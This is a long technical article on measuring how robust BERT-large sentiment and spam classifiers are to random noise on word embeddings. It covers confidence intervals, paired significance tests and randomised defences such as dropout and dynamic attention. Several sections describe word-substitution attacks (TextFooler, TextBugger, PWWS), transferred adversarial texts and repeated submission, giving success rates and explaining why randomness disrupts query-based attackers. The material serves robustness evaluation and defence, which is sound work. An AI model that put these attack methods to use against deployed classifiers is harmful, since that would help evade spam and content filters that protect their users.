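- 67% with 1,000 copies.

The classifier hasn't changed, but the percentage can only fall as *n* grows, and here it approaches 60%. A model that scores 85% in a study with 100 copies could easily be weaker than one that scores 75% in a study with 500.

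Noting the number of copies in step 4 solves part of this problem with little extra work. A text that first fails on copy 230 would have passed a test with 100 copies and failed one with 300. One run with 500 copies therefore also gives the score for every smaller number of copies, but not for any larger number.

Counting a text as a failure after any wrong answer can change the percentage considerably, as an experiment by Shen and colleagues on randomised models shows. They took texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the static classifier and gave them to the randomised versions. The version with dropout got 46.56% of them wrong on a single run. When they ran each text ten times and applied this rule, the figure rose to 93.21%. With dynamic attention, it rose only from 33.48% to 47.51%.

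The second result shows that some texts are more likely to fail than others. If every text had had the same 33.48% chance of a wrong answer on each run, 98% of them would have failed at least once in ten runs. The actual figure was less than half that, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the texts. With noisy copies, too, the percentage depends on how the failure probabilities are spread over the texts, so a tester can't calculate the average *p* from it.

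### What a pass says about one text

A fail is more conclusive than a pass because, for a static model, one misclassified copy proves that some disturbance changes the answer. Webb and colleagues note the same imbalance in their method, which gives a guarantee when it finds a violation but only a statistical estimate when it finds none.

To see how much 500 correct copies tell us, we can ask how large *p* could be without making such a run surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, work this out for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. They set the chance of seeing no events equal to α, the risk of error we are willing to accept, and solve for the event rate:

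(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n).

For 500 copies and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe a shortcut called the "rule of three". After *n* trials with no events, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, which also gives 0.6% for 500 copies.

A pass is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 0.6%, or one wrong answer in 170 noisy copies, so it doesn't show that *p* is zero. Carter and Woolson give the same warning about drugs, where the absence of side effects in a handful of patients can be mistaken for proof of safety. In one of their examples, none of seven patients had hearing loss, which is enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 31%. That limit is useful for screening treatments, but it is far from showing that a treatment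 is harmless.

Their formula can also give the number of copies needed for a chosen bound. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1% requires 2,995 copies of one text without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% requires almost 30,000. A bound ten times smaller always requires about ten times as many copies.

Pooling the texts that passed gives an invalid bound, because the tester picked them for having no errors. If 150 reviews pass, the tester has 75,000 copies with no errors, and the rule of three would put the bound at 0.004%. But some of those reviews may well have passed by luck. If 20 reviews in the sample each had a failure probability of 0.6%, we would expect one of them to pass.

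### Uncertainty from using only 200 texts

The 200 reviews are a sample of all the reviews the classifier might be given, and another 200 would give a somewhat different percentage. A confidence interval shows how large this sampling uncertainty is. If we drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true percentage.

The textbook interval for a proportion is *q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/N), where *q* is the observed share. It works badly when *q* is near 0% or 100%. If all 200 texts pass, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the true share were certain to be 100%. This can easily happen at the weakest noise levels if the tester has removed the mislabelled texts.

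The textbook interval can also be unreliable away from the extremes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true value. With 100 observations, a "95%" interval contains the true share 95.2% of the time when that share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 10.7%. With 592 observations and a true share of 0.5%, the figure is only 79.2%. The same results apply to true shares of 89.4%, 89.3% and 99.5%, because the formula is symmetric in passes and fails.

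Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar shortfall in simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals captured the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping, which redraws the data many times with replacement, also fell short. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The errors are smaller with 200 texts, but a better formula is just as easy to use.

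Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues both recommend the Wilson interval. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[ q + z²/(2N) ± z√( q(1 − q)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N).

The extra terms pull the centre of the interval slightly towards 50% and keep its width above zero. If 180 of 200 texts pass, *q* is 0.9 and the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. SciPy, a free Python library, can compute the interval from these two counts.

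| Texts passing out of 200 | Statistical robustness | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% |
| 180 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 150 | 75% | 68.6% to 80.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

For more than 40 observations, Brown and colleagues favour a simpler, rougher method that can be done by hand. For a 95% interval, it amounts to adding two passes and two fails to the data before using the textbook formula. With 180 passes out of 200, this gives 182 out of 204 and an interval of 85.0% to 93.5%.

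Shen and colleagues do not discuss this uncertainty. With 200 reviews, any percentage in the middle of their range could be off by six or seven points in either direction. Using 1,000 texts would narrow the interval around 90% to 88.0% to 91.7%.

The Wilson interval also accounts for randomness in the noise. A borderline review that passes on one run and fails on the next adds to the variation between samples in the same way as a different choice of reviews would. To get a more precise percentage, the tester needs more texts, not more copies per text, because changing the number of copies changes the quantity that the test measures.

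All of this assumes that the texts are independent. Reviews of the same product, or several by the same buyer, tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 unrelated reviews. Bowyer and colleagues show that ordinary intervals are too narrow when questions are grouped like this. The Amazon collection has 3.6 million reviews, so a random 200 will contain few such groups, but a small company testing a classifier on its own customer emails should check for them.

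### Cost, and reusing the noise

Testing every copy requires 1.4 million classifications for one model at one modification rate, or 16.8 million for four models at three rates each. At an assumed speed of 1,000 short reviews per second, the single-model run takes about 23 minutes and the full set takes a little under five hours.

Stopping at the first error cuts this by an amount that depends on how fragile the texts are. The expected number of copies for a text is

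(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

For *n* = 500, this comes to 10 copies when *p* is 10%, 99 when it is 1%, and 394 when it is 0.1%. A text that never fails needs all 500. For the imaginary classifier above, where 60% of the texts never fail, early stopping would save only about a fifth of the work. It saves much more when the noise is strong and the model is weak. Graphics processors work fastest on many inputs at once, so the tester would run perhaps 50 copies at a time and stop after the first batch with an error.

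A riskier shortcut is to skip all higher strengths once a text has failed. A text can fail at 1.2 and pass at 1.3, either because the noise drawn at 1.3 happened to be less disruptive or because the classifier's regions have irregular shapes. Skipping would count those passes as fails, so the curve could never rise, which would hide one of the few signs of how noisy the measurement is.

It is better to reuse the same noise at every strength. For each text, the tester draws 500 sets of tokens and 500 sets of standard Gaussian numbers once, then multiplies those numbers by a different σ for each strength. Copy 17 of a review then has noise on the same tokens and in the same directions at every strength, and only the size of the noise changes. The tester can also reuse the draws for every model with the same tokens and embedding size, such as the four versions in Shen and colleagues.

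Sharing the noise leaves the expected percentage at each point unchanged but makes differences between points more reliable. For example, if two identical static models are tested with separate noise on a review with a failure probability of 0.14%, one passes and the other fails about half the time by chance. With shared noise, they always agree, so a disagreement between two static models reflects a real difference in how they handle those copies. The drawback is that the same random draws affect every point on a curve. A smooth curve is therefore no evidence that its overall height is right, and the Wilson intervals are still necessary.

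The tester doesn't have to store the noise, which would take up about 1.2 gigabytes for reviews with three noisy tokens. A random number generator can reproduce the same draws from a starting number, or seed, computed from the text's number and the copy's number. The noise needs its own generator, separate from the model's. Otherwise, resetting the seed for each copy also resets the internal randomness of a randomised model, so the model makes the same "random" choices for a given copy at every noise strength.

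Shared noise also makes early stopping work better. If the classifier mislabels a copy at 1.2, it may well mislabel that copy again at 1.3, so the tester can run that copy first. Fragile texts then often fail on the first or second try. Reordering the 500 copies does not affect whether all of them are correct, but the position of the first error no longer gives the score for smaller numbers of copies. Anyone who wants those scores has to run the copies in their original order.

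## Reading the curve and comparing models

A robustness curve shows the percentage of texts that still pass at each noise strength. A text's breaking strength is the lowest noise strength at which it fails the all-correct rule. If every text that fails at one strength also fails at all higher strengths, the curve's height at 1.5 is the percentage of texts with a breaking strength above 1.5. Real texts sometimes pass again at a higher strength, so the curve's height only roughly equals that percentage.

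*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) uses a similar curve for deliberate disturbances. That curve plots the share of inputs for which some disturbance up to a given size causes a wrong answer, so it rises with size instead of falling.

### The parts of a curve

The value at zero noise is the starting level. For a static model, it equals the clean accuracy on the test texts, or 100% if the tester has removed the texts that the model mislabels. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, point out that robustness reveals little about a model that performs badly without noise. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless, but noise never changes its answers, so on a balanced set of reviews its curve is a flat line at 50%. Shen and colleagues'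 curves start at a noise strength of 0.9, so they don't show the starting levels.

The point where the curve starts to fall depends on the most fragile texts. With 200 texts, each one accounts for half a percentage point, so the first visible dip may come from only one or two of them. It is safer to report the noise strength at which the curve has dropped five points (ten texts) below its starting level. If the curve is already far below its starting level at the weakest noise tested, the fall began at a lower strength, and the test needs to include weaker noise.

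The steeper the curve, the more similar the texts' breaking strengths. A drop from 70% to 50% between noise strengths 1.5 and 1.6 means about 40 of 200 texts break within that step. A gentle slope means some texts break under weak noise and others withstand much stronger noise. Levene and Harris describe the whole shape by fitting the Gompertz function, an S-shaped growth curve, to their measurements. Their curves plot prediction error rather than a count of texts, but a tester could fit a statistical robustness curve in the same way.

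The strength at which half the texts fail is the median breaking strength. It usually lies between two tested strengths, μ₁ and μ₂, with percentages q₁ and q₂ on either side of 50, and a straight line between them gives

μ₅₀ = μ₁ + (μ₂ − μ₁)(q₁ − 50)/(q₁ − q₂).

If 56% of texts pass at 1.5 and 46% at 1.6, the half-failure strength, μ₅₀, is 1.56. Its precision depends on how steeply the curve falls near 50%. With 200 texts, the Wilson interval around 50% extends about seven points on each side. This makes μ₅₀ uncertain by about 0.07 if the curve falls ten points per step of 0.1, and by about 0.23 if it falls three points per step. If the curve never reaches 50%, the tester should report "above 2.2" rather than extend the line.

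As with single percentages, two curves are comparable only if the number of copies and the modification rate match.

### Curves that cross

Suppose we test two models on the same ten reviews at five strengths. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Strength (μ) | Reviews that model A passes | Reviews that model B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
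| 2.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

Model A does better with weak noise and model B with strong noise. Both average 60%, so a reader who sees only the average will think them equally robust, although they are 20 points apart at four of the five strengths. The average also depends on the range of strengths tested. A leads by 83% to 70% if the tester stops at strength 1.5, but B leads by 50% to 37% if the tester starts there.

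The half-failure strength is also not enough to choose between the models. It is 1.6 for A and 1.8 for B, which favours B, but it doesn't reflect that B already fails on two reviews at a strength of 0.9. If most of the word swaps we worry about have a length near 1.2, A is the better choice.

Curves measured on real networks can also cross. Risse and colleagues compared four networks, each trained in a different way to resist disturbance, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. At a disturbance of 1/255 of the pixel range, the network with adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images) had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92%, while the error of another network had risen from 43% to only 73%. They also prove that for any two separate sets of disturbance sizes, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error throughout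 the first set and the other throughout the second. Yet 12 of the 22 recent papers they checked reported results for only one size.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows another weakness of averages in evaluating smoothed classifiers. Improvements on easy inputs dominate the average certified radius (the radius is the provably safe distance around an input), and a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. Sun and colleagues reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with methods that included discarding hard images during training.

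Easy texts distort the average height of a robustness curve less, because each text can pass at most 14 noise strengths. But gains on easy texts can still cancel losses on fragile ones, so reports should show the whole curve next to any average.

### Comparing two models on the same texts

Both models read the same texts, so the tester can use a paired test to check whether a gap at one noise strength is more than luck. McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the models disagree, because texts that both pass or both fail don't help to decide which model is better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data.

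Here is an invented result for 200 reviews at one strength, where a static model passes 150 and a version with dropout passes 125:

| | Dropout version passes | Dropout version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Static model passes** | 118 | 32 |
| **Static model fails** | 7 | 43 |

The models disagree on 39 reviews. If they were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the split would be close to even. Here it is 32 to 7. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

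χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 24²/39 ≈ 14.8.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally robust. Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this version when there are at least 25 disagreements and computes the exact coin-toss probability when there are fewer.

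Separate confidence intervals would have made the same result look doubtful because they overlap slightly. The Wilson interval is 68.6% to 80.5% for the static model and 55.6% to 68.9% for the dropout version. Each interval allows for the possibility that the 200 reviews are unusually easy or hard, but that would affect both models alike, so comparing them review by review largely removes the effect. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich found in 1998 that McNemar's test was preferable to comparing two proportions as if they were unrelated.

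A small gap between two models can easily be due to chance. Suppose a third model passes 147 of the 200 reviews, including 7 that the static model fails, and fails 10 that the static model passes. The exact p-value is 0.63, so two equally robust models would often produce a split like this. Even if the third model lost four reviews and gained none, the p-value would be 0.125. If it gained none, it would have to lose at least six for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

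Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. The probability that a test detects a real difference is called its statistical power. For a language benchmark with 147 items, Card and colleagues estimate that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 percentage points for the test to have 80% power. With 200 reviews and disagreement on 17 of them, the difference would have to be just under six points for the same power. Detecting a real loss of 1.5 points would take around 3,000 reviews at the same rate of disagreement. Card and colleagues also warn that when a small test does produce a significant result, the measured difference tends to be larger than the real one.

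Testing at 14 strengths creates 14 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) describes for comparisons of hate-speech detectors, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.0036 for 14 tests. This is stricter than necessary here, because most texts get nearly the same result at neighbouring strengths. It's simpler to pick one strength before running anything and compare the models at that strength. The tester could also count how many strengths each text passes under each model and compare the two counts text by text. That gives a single test for the whole curve, but it would show no difference between models A and B above.

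### The published comparison

Shen and colleagues compared four versions of BERT-large: the static original, one with dynamic attention, one with dropout left on at test time, and a "fusion" version with both. In the fine-tuned classifier, dynamic attention masks a random number of tokens in each layer, between 10% and 20% of the text's length. For a 36-token text, that means three to seven tokens, and the software draws a new number for each of the 24 layers. It ranks tokens by the total attention each receives from all the tokens in the text, summed across the layer's 16 parallel attention units.

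The static model was the most robust. Dynamic attention kept 98% of its robustness on average, while dropout and the fusion version kept 83%.

The results are in bar charts, one for each modification rate, and the text doesn't list percentages for individual noise strengths. At the 10% rate, the static model scores highest, and dynamic attention scores higher than the other two randomised versions, dropout and fusion, across the noise strengths. Fusion does better than dropout in most cases. The order is the same at 20% and 40%. As the noise gets stronger or affects more tokens, dynamic attention stays close to the static model, while the scores for dropout and fusion drop quickly.

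The 83% average is a single figure for two models, even though one of them usually scores higher. Shen and colleagues don't state in the paper which modification rates the averages include, but their conference slides show both figures next to the charts for all three rates, so the averages probably include them all. Because the averages are relative, they don't show how many points a model loses. A model that keeps 98% of its score loses 1.8 points if it started at 90%, but only 0.4 if it started at 20%. An average of 83% could also combine, say, 95% at the weakest noise with 60% at the strongest, which would fit the quick decline in the charts.

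Shen and colleagues report no error bars or significance test for these results. With 200 reviews, a 2% loss is at most four reviews, or three if the static model passes 150. McNemar's test can't distinguish a loss that small from chance at any single strength. The results at all 14 strengths come from the same 200 reviews, so a small gap that recurs along the curve isn't 14 separate confirmations. The data support the claim that dynamic attention is close to the static model, but not that it is slightly worse.

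The loss from dropout is probably real. If 150 reviews pass with the static model, a 17% loss is about 25 reviews, as in the invented table. The split could be less lopsided than 32 to 7 and still be significant. Near the bottom of the curve, where perhaps 20 reviews still pass, the same relative loss is only three or four reviews, too few to show a real difference.

### Why a randomised model scores lower

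Shen and colleagues explain the result by saying that a randomised model is robust only where all its internal states are. An internal state is one outcome of the model's random draws, such as one choice of how many tokens to mask in each layer. The region where all the states are robust can't be larger than the region where any one of them is. Shen and colleagues also use this argument to explain why some attacks succeed more often on the randomised versions than on the static model.

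The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the overlap is smaller than the static model's safe region, because the static model isn't one of the states. In a text of 36 tokens, dynamic attention always masks at least three tokens per layer. Dropout almost never leaves every unit on, and even a run with nothing dropped would differ from the static model, because standard software enlarges the remaining values by a ninth to compensate for the missing ones. Some texts could therefore be safer in every state of a randomised model than in the static one.

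The fusion version also fits this explanation poorly, because it has two sources of randomness yet usually beats dropout alone. More randomness therefore doesn't always mean less robustness, and how well the individual states handle noise must matter too. Shen and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that masking the most attended tokens spreads information more evenly through the network, so less is lost when dropout switches units off.

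The noise test also doesn't measure the overlap. With five possible numbers of masked tokens in each of 24 layers, dynamic attention has 5²⁴ states for a 36-token text, or about 60 million billion. The 500 copies sample at most 500 of them, each with a different draw of noise. The test will almost certainly miss a state that fails one time in a million. The score depends on the average failure probability over noise and states together.

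A randomised model can score poorly on this average even without noise. A static model gives the same answer all 500 times, so an undisturbed text that it labels correctly always passes. If a randomised model has a 0.5% chance of mislabelling that text on each run, its chance of labelling it correctly all 500 times is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%.

If one text in ten had this 0.5% chance of error and the rest had none, clean accuracy would drop by only 0.05 percentage points, but statistical robustness at zero noise would drop by about nine.

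The same effect occurs at every strength. Suppose that, for some text, half of a model's states never fail and the other half fail on 1% of noise copies. If we freeze the model in one randomly chosen state for all 500 copies, the text passes about 50% of the time. If the model draws a new state for every copy, each copy has a 0.5% chance of failing and the text passes only 8% of the time, even though the states are equally good. Because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of *p*, drawing a new state each time can never give a higher expected score than the average of the frozen states.

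*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the equivalent argument about an attacker who keeps submitting the same input. The paper calls this effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a randomised classifier's accuracy fell with each extra attempt, while the accuracy of a version with fixed randomness stayed level.

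Whether the penalty is fair therefore depends on how people use the classifier. A 0.5% chance of error is a serious weakness if a spammer can send the same email 500 times. But if the classifier is used only once on each review, a score of 8% makes it look much less reliable than it is.

Shen and colleagues ran undisturbed texts 100 times each and measured the standard deviation of the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the fine-tuned Amazon models, the average standard deviation was 0.027 with dynamic attention, 0.029 with dropout and 0.060 with both. They conclude that clean texts "will barely be misclassified". But even rare errors matter under the all-correct rule, where one error in 200 runs usually means failure, and the average can be low even if a few borderline texts vary a lot.

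These figures still count somewhat against the idea that internal randomness alone explains the gap. Dynamic attention and dropout vary almost equally on clean texts, yet dynamic attention keeps 98% of the static model's robustness and dropout only 83%. On texts that TextFooler had altered, the standard deviation rose to 0.37 with dropout but only 0.10 with dynamic attention. Dropout may therefore become unstable mainly when the text is already disturbed.

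The penalty makes dynamic attention's 98% more impressive, since its frozen states would score at least as well on average. The 83% is harder to interpret, because dropout may have made the model less tolerant of noise or only less consistent from run to run.

### Separating noise from internal randomness

Three controls would help to tell these possibilities apart, and Shen and colleagues report none of them for this test.

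The control that takes the least compute is to run every text 500 times at zero noise and apply the all-correct rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the static model passes 186 reviews at zero noise and 150 at a strength of 1.5, while the dropout version passes 170 and 125. The gap between them is 25 reviews at 1.5, but 16 at zero noise. Adding noise made the dropout version fail 45 more reviews and the static model 36 more. In practice the two effects won't add up quite this neatly, because the texts that a model mislabels without noise are often ones it would mislabel with noise anyway. The control takes as many runs as testing one extra strength. Shen and colleagues ran each clean text 100 times, and could have had a smaller version of this control if they had counted wrong labels as well as measuring confidence.

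Fixing the model's internal randomness shows how well the states themselves tolerate noise. The tester draws one state for a text, keeps it for all 500 copies, then repeats the test with perhaps ten different states and averages the scores. If the frozen dropout model matches the static one, dropout's low score comes from redrawing the state. If it still scores much lower, switching off units reduces tolerance to noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a similar check for attacks, in which the researcher fixes one random choice and then gradually restores the randomness.

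Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then denoises it. Under attack, it classified 67% of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with full randomness. A noise test should show the opposite trend. An attacker can tailor an input to one fixed state, but random noise isn't tailored to any state, so adding states can only lower the expected score or leave it unchanged.

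To freeze a state when software processes 50 copies at once, the tester has to apply one dropout pattern to the whole batch. Dropout normally switches off different units for each copy, so resetting the random seed before each batch doesn't give all 50 the same state. With dynamic attention, the tester can fix how many tokens each layer masks, but the noise may still change which tokens receive the most attention.

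A majority vote removes occasional errors. The model classifies each noise copy five times, with a new state each time, and the most common label is its answer. With a 0.5% chance of error per run, at least three of five runs go wrong only about once in 800,000 votes, so the text's chance of passing rises from 8% to 99.9%. A copy that most states get wrong still fails. Five runs is a reasonable starting point, because Lucas and colleagues found that random and fixed versions of a voting classifier reached the same accuracy under attack at around five votes.

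Voting takes five times as much computation, and the test then measures the combined classifier instead of a single state. The combined classifier can be more robust than any of its states, so a high score with voting doesn't show that the individual states are robust. The score applies to the deployed system only if that system also uses voting.

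## What the result says about word-substitution attacks

A text that passes the noise test at a strength of 1.5 can still fail when an attacker swaps one of its words for a synonym whose embedding is 1.5 away. The noise and the swap move the word's embedding equally far but in different directions, and in 1,024 dimensions the direction matters much more than the distance.

### Where the noisy embeddings end up

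Suppose a word has the embedding **x** and a synonym, **x′**, lies 1.5 away. A noisy embedding ends up nearer to the synonym than to the original word only if the noise carries it more than halfway along the line between them, a distance of 0.75. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the part of it that lies along any one line is a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At a strength of 1.5, σ is about 0.047. Getting past the halfway point would therefore take a draw of

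0.75/0.047 ≈ 16 standard deviations.

The chance that a noisy copy lands closer to the synonym than to the original word is about 1 in 10⁵⁷, so in practice no test will produce one. Changing the noise strength doesn't help, because whenever the noise is as long as the distance to the synonym, the halfway point is √d/2 standard deviations away, where d is the number of dimensions.

In a typical copy, the noise moves the embedding about 0.05 towards or away from the synonym, which is 3% of the distance between the two words. Nearly all the rest of the noise is at right angles to the line between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the noisy embedding is √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 from the synonym, further than the original word. The noise would almost never reach closer neighbours either. Li and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.77 between BERT's most common words and their nearest neighbours,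 and moving even halfway to a neighbour at that distance would take a draw of 8 standard deviations.

The 500 copies therefore lie around the original words, but not near any replacement. This matters because research on image classifiers shows that classifiers tolerate more disturbance in some directions than in others.

### Random and worst-case disturbance

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares two distances for the same input. The worst-case distance, or robustness radius, is the length of the shortest shift that changes the classifier's answer. The random distance is how far the input must move in a randomly chosen direction before the answer changes.

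The comparison is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary between its two answers is flat, and a random direction in *d* dimensions runs almost parallel to it, so only about 1/√d of each step brings the input closer to the boundary. The random distance is therefore around √d times the worst-case distance, or 32 times in 1,024 dimensions.

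Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which an attacker can search for the best shift, but only within *m* randomly chosen dimensions. The ratio then falls to √(d/m). With 10 of 1,024 dimensions, the attacker needs a shift about 10 times the worst-case distance instead of 32 times, so even a limited choice helps the attacker a lot. A word-substitution attacker also has a limited choice, although a list of ten synonyms offers only ten points, not every combination of ten directions.

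For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem gives these ratios only when the boundary is nearly flat. In the purely random case, the boundary can bend no more sharply than a ball whose radius is over 5*d* times the worst-case distance, or more than 5,000 times in 1,024 dimensions. The researchers couldn't measure this bending directly in large networks, so they checked the predicted ratios instead. For three types of image network, the measured distances were on average 0% to 10% longer than predicted, in searches covering from a hundredth of the dimensions to all of them.

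Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, came closer to the noise test for text. They asked how long Gaussian noise must be before the classifier gets a given share, ε, of the noisy inputs wrong. Their theorem also allows noise that affects only some of the input numbers, as when a tester disturbs 3 tokens out of 30. If we hold the other tokens fixed and measure the worst-case distance within the noisy ones, the noise on each token has to be between

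√d / √(2 ln(1/ε)) and √d / √(1 − √(3ε))

times that distance for a linear classifier.

For a nonlinear classifier, Franceschi and colleagues require a boundary that is "locally approximately flat", meaning that it fits between two parallel planes near the point closest to the input, out to roughly the length of the noise. They derived estimates for several kinds of random noise and found them accurate for a large image network.

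The estimates became less accurate when the noise affected only a particular group of pixels. In a test on 30,000 photographs, the researchers added noise only to nearly white pixels. They predicted a ratio between half and twice √d, but photographs with a lot of white often tolerated more noise than predicted. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so noise on them wouldn't be representative of noise on the whole picture. Words differ in the same way, since noise on "the" will probably affect a review's label less than noise on "love".

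Neither study tested text, and we don't know whether the decision boundary in BERT is flat enough for the √d ratio to hold. Noise of length 1.5 may be as long as the embedding it is added to, so the boundary would have to stay flat over a very large change to the word. If the boundary curves towards the text, random noise can reach it sooner than the ratio predicts.

### A linear example

A linear classifier is still useful for seeing roughly how much a pass could tell us. Suppose the noise always affects the same tokens and the boundary lies at a distance *r* from the text, measured within those tokens. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many tokens are noisy. A copy fails if this part exceeds *r*, so the failure probability is

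p = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(−*t*) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls more than *t* below zero.

A text has an even chance of passing all 500 copies when *p* is 0.14%. This corresponds to a boundary 2.99 standard deviations away, which at a strength of 1.5 gives

r = 2.99 × 0.047 ≈ 0.14.

The noise is 1.5 long, yet a text can have an even chance of passing when a shift of only 0.14 in the right direction would change its label. The noise is about 11 times as long as the worst-case shift, which is within the range of 9 to 33 that the theorem by Franceschi and colleagues gives for this ε. (It is less than 32 because the all-correct rule reacts to rare failures, not typical ones.)

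| Strength (μ) | Noise scale (σ) | Boundary distance for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| 2.2 | 0.069 | 0.21 |

For a linear classifier, therefore, the range from 0.9 to 2.2 tests whether the boundary is more than 0.08 to 0.21 away. The synonyms used to set the ends of the 0.9 to 2.2 range are about ten times further away than those distances.

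A synonym 1.5 away from the original word changes the label if at least 0.14 of that distance, or about 9%, is towards the boundary. Its direction can therefore be 84° away from the shortest route to the boundary and still change the label. Synonyms probably don't lie in random directions from the original word, because the classifier learned its weights from real words and should respond most strongly to the kinds of differences that exist between words. If the directions were random, only about one swap in 700 would change the label, and swaps would be as harmless as noise.

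An attacker can also try several synonyms for each word and keep the most damaging one. The effects of these swaps also add up. Three swaps that each move the text 0.05 towards the boundary are harmless on their own, but together they move it 0.15, which is enough to cross. Random noise on three tokens partly cancels out because it pushes in unrelated directions.

### What the attacks did to the four models

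Shen and colleagues attacked the same four versions of BERT-large that they put through the noise test, so the two kinds of test can be roughly compared. The next table gives results for the fine-tuned Amazon classifiers. The study dates from 2023 and Google released BERT-large in 2018, so these results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool a current system.

In the first three columns of figures, the attacker could query the classifier repeatedly, see its confidence after each change and adjust the text. An attack succeeded when the classifier gave the wrong label with a confidence above 0.6. For the last two columns, the researchers gave the other versions the texts that TextFooler had used to fool the static model, first once and then up to ten times.

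| Model | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS | Transferred TextFooler texts, one try | Same texts, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 38.06% | 47.53% | 61.29% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic attention | 41.85% | 52.90% | 55.29% | 33.48% | 47.51% |
| Dropout | 35.84% | 45.18% | 45.06% | 46.56% | 93.21% |
| Both | 43.91% | 50.87% | 50.54% | 31.67% | 55.66% |

*(Attack success rates; lower is better for the classifier. The static model's 100% is true by construction.)*

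When the attacker can query the model, all three attacks succeed least often against dropout, although it did poorly on the noise test. The static model did best on the noise test, but PWWS fools it more often than any other model. The static model's percentages are consistent with 930 attacked texts. With that many, a two-point difference, such as the one between dropout and the static model under TextFooler, could easily be chance, but the 16-point difference under PWWS is too large to explain that way.

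The ranking also depends on how the researchers adapted the model. With prefix-tuning, TextFooler fooled the static model 78.48% of the time and the dropout version 53.18%. With prompt-tuning, dropout hardly helped (77.70% against 75.22%), and dynamic attention did best, at 65.63%. The noise test may have used any of the three adaptation methods, so comparing it with the table is a little uncertain.

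### Why the two tests disagree

Randomness can protect a classifier from an attacker without making it more tolerant of changed words. An attack that queries the model uses the returned confidence to judge which changes are working. If that confidence varies randomly, the attack keeps some useless changes and discards some useful ones. TextFooler needed 379 queries on average against the static model and 745 against the dropout version. Random noise doesn't depend on the model's answers, so dropout can't disrupt it in this way.

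The spam detection results support this explanation. All three randomised versions cut TextFooler's success rate on the Enron emails from 44% to between 14% and 16%. The smaller safe region that Shen and colleagues attribute to randomised models can't explain such a large improvement, so the disruption to the attacker's search must have outweighed any loss of tolerance.

Chance also raises the measured success rate of attacks, because an attack on a randomised model succeeds as soon as one run gives the wrong label, even if the next run would have been correct. When Shen and colleagues resubmitted the texts that TextFooler had used to fool the dynamic-attention model, only 24.80% fooled it again. The figure was 26.30% for the model with dropout and 12.88% for the model with both dynamic attention and dropout.

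Multiplying these figures by the original success rates gives the share of all attacked texts for which TextFooler finds an altered version that fools the model again on a fresh run. This share is about 13% for dynamic attention, 12% for dropout and 7% for both together, compared with 48% for the static model. Every randomised version is therefore far safer than the static model against an attacker who prepares the text on an identical copy of the model and can submit it only once, although the noise test suggests the opposite.

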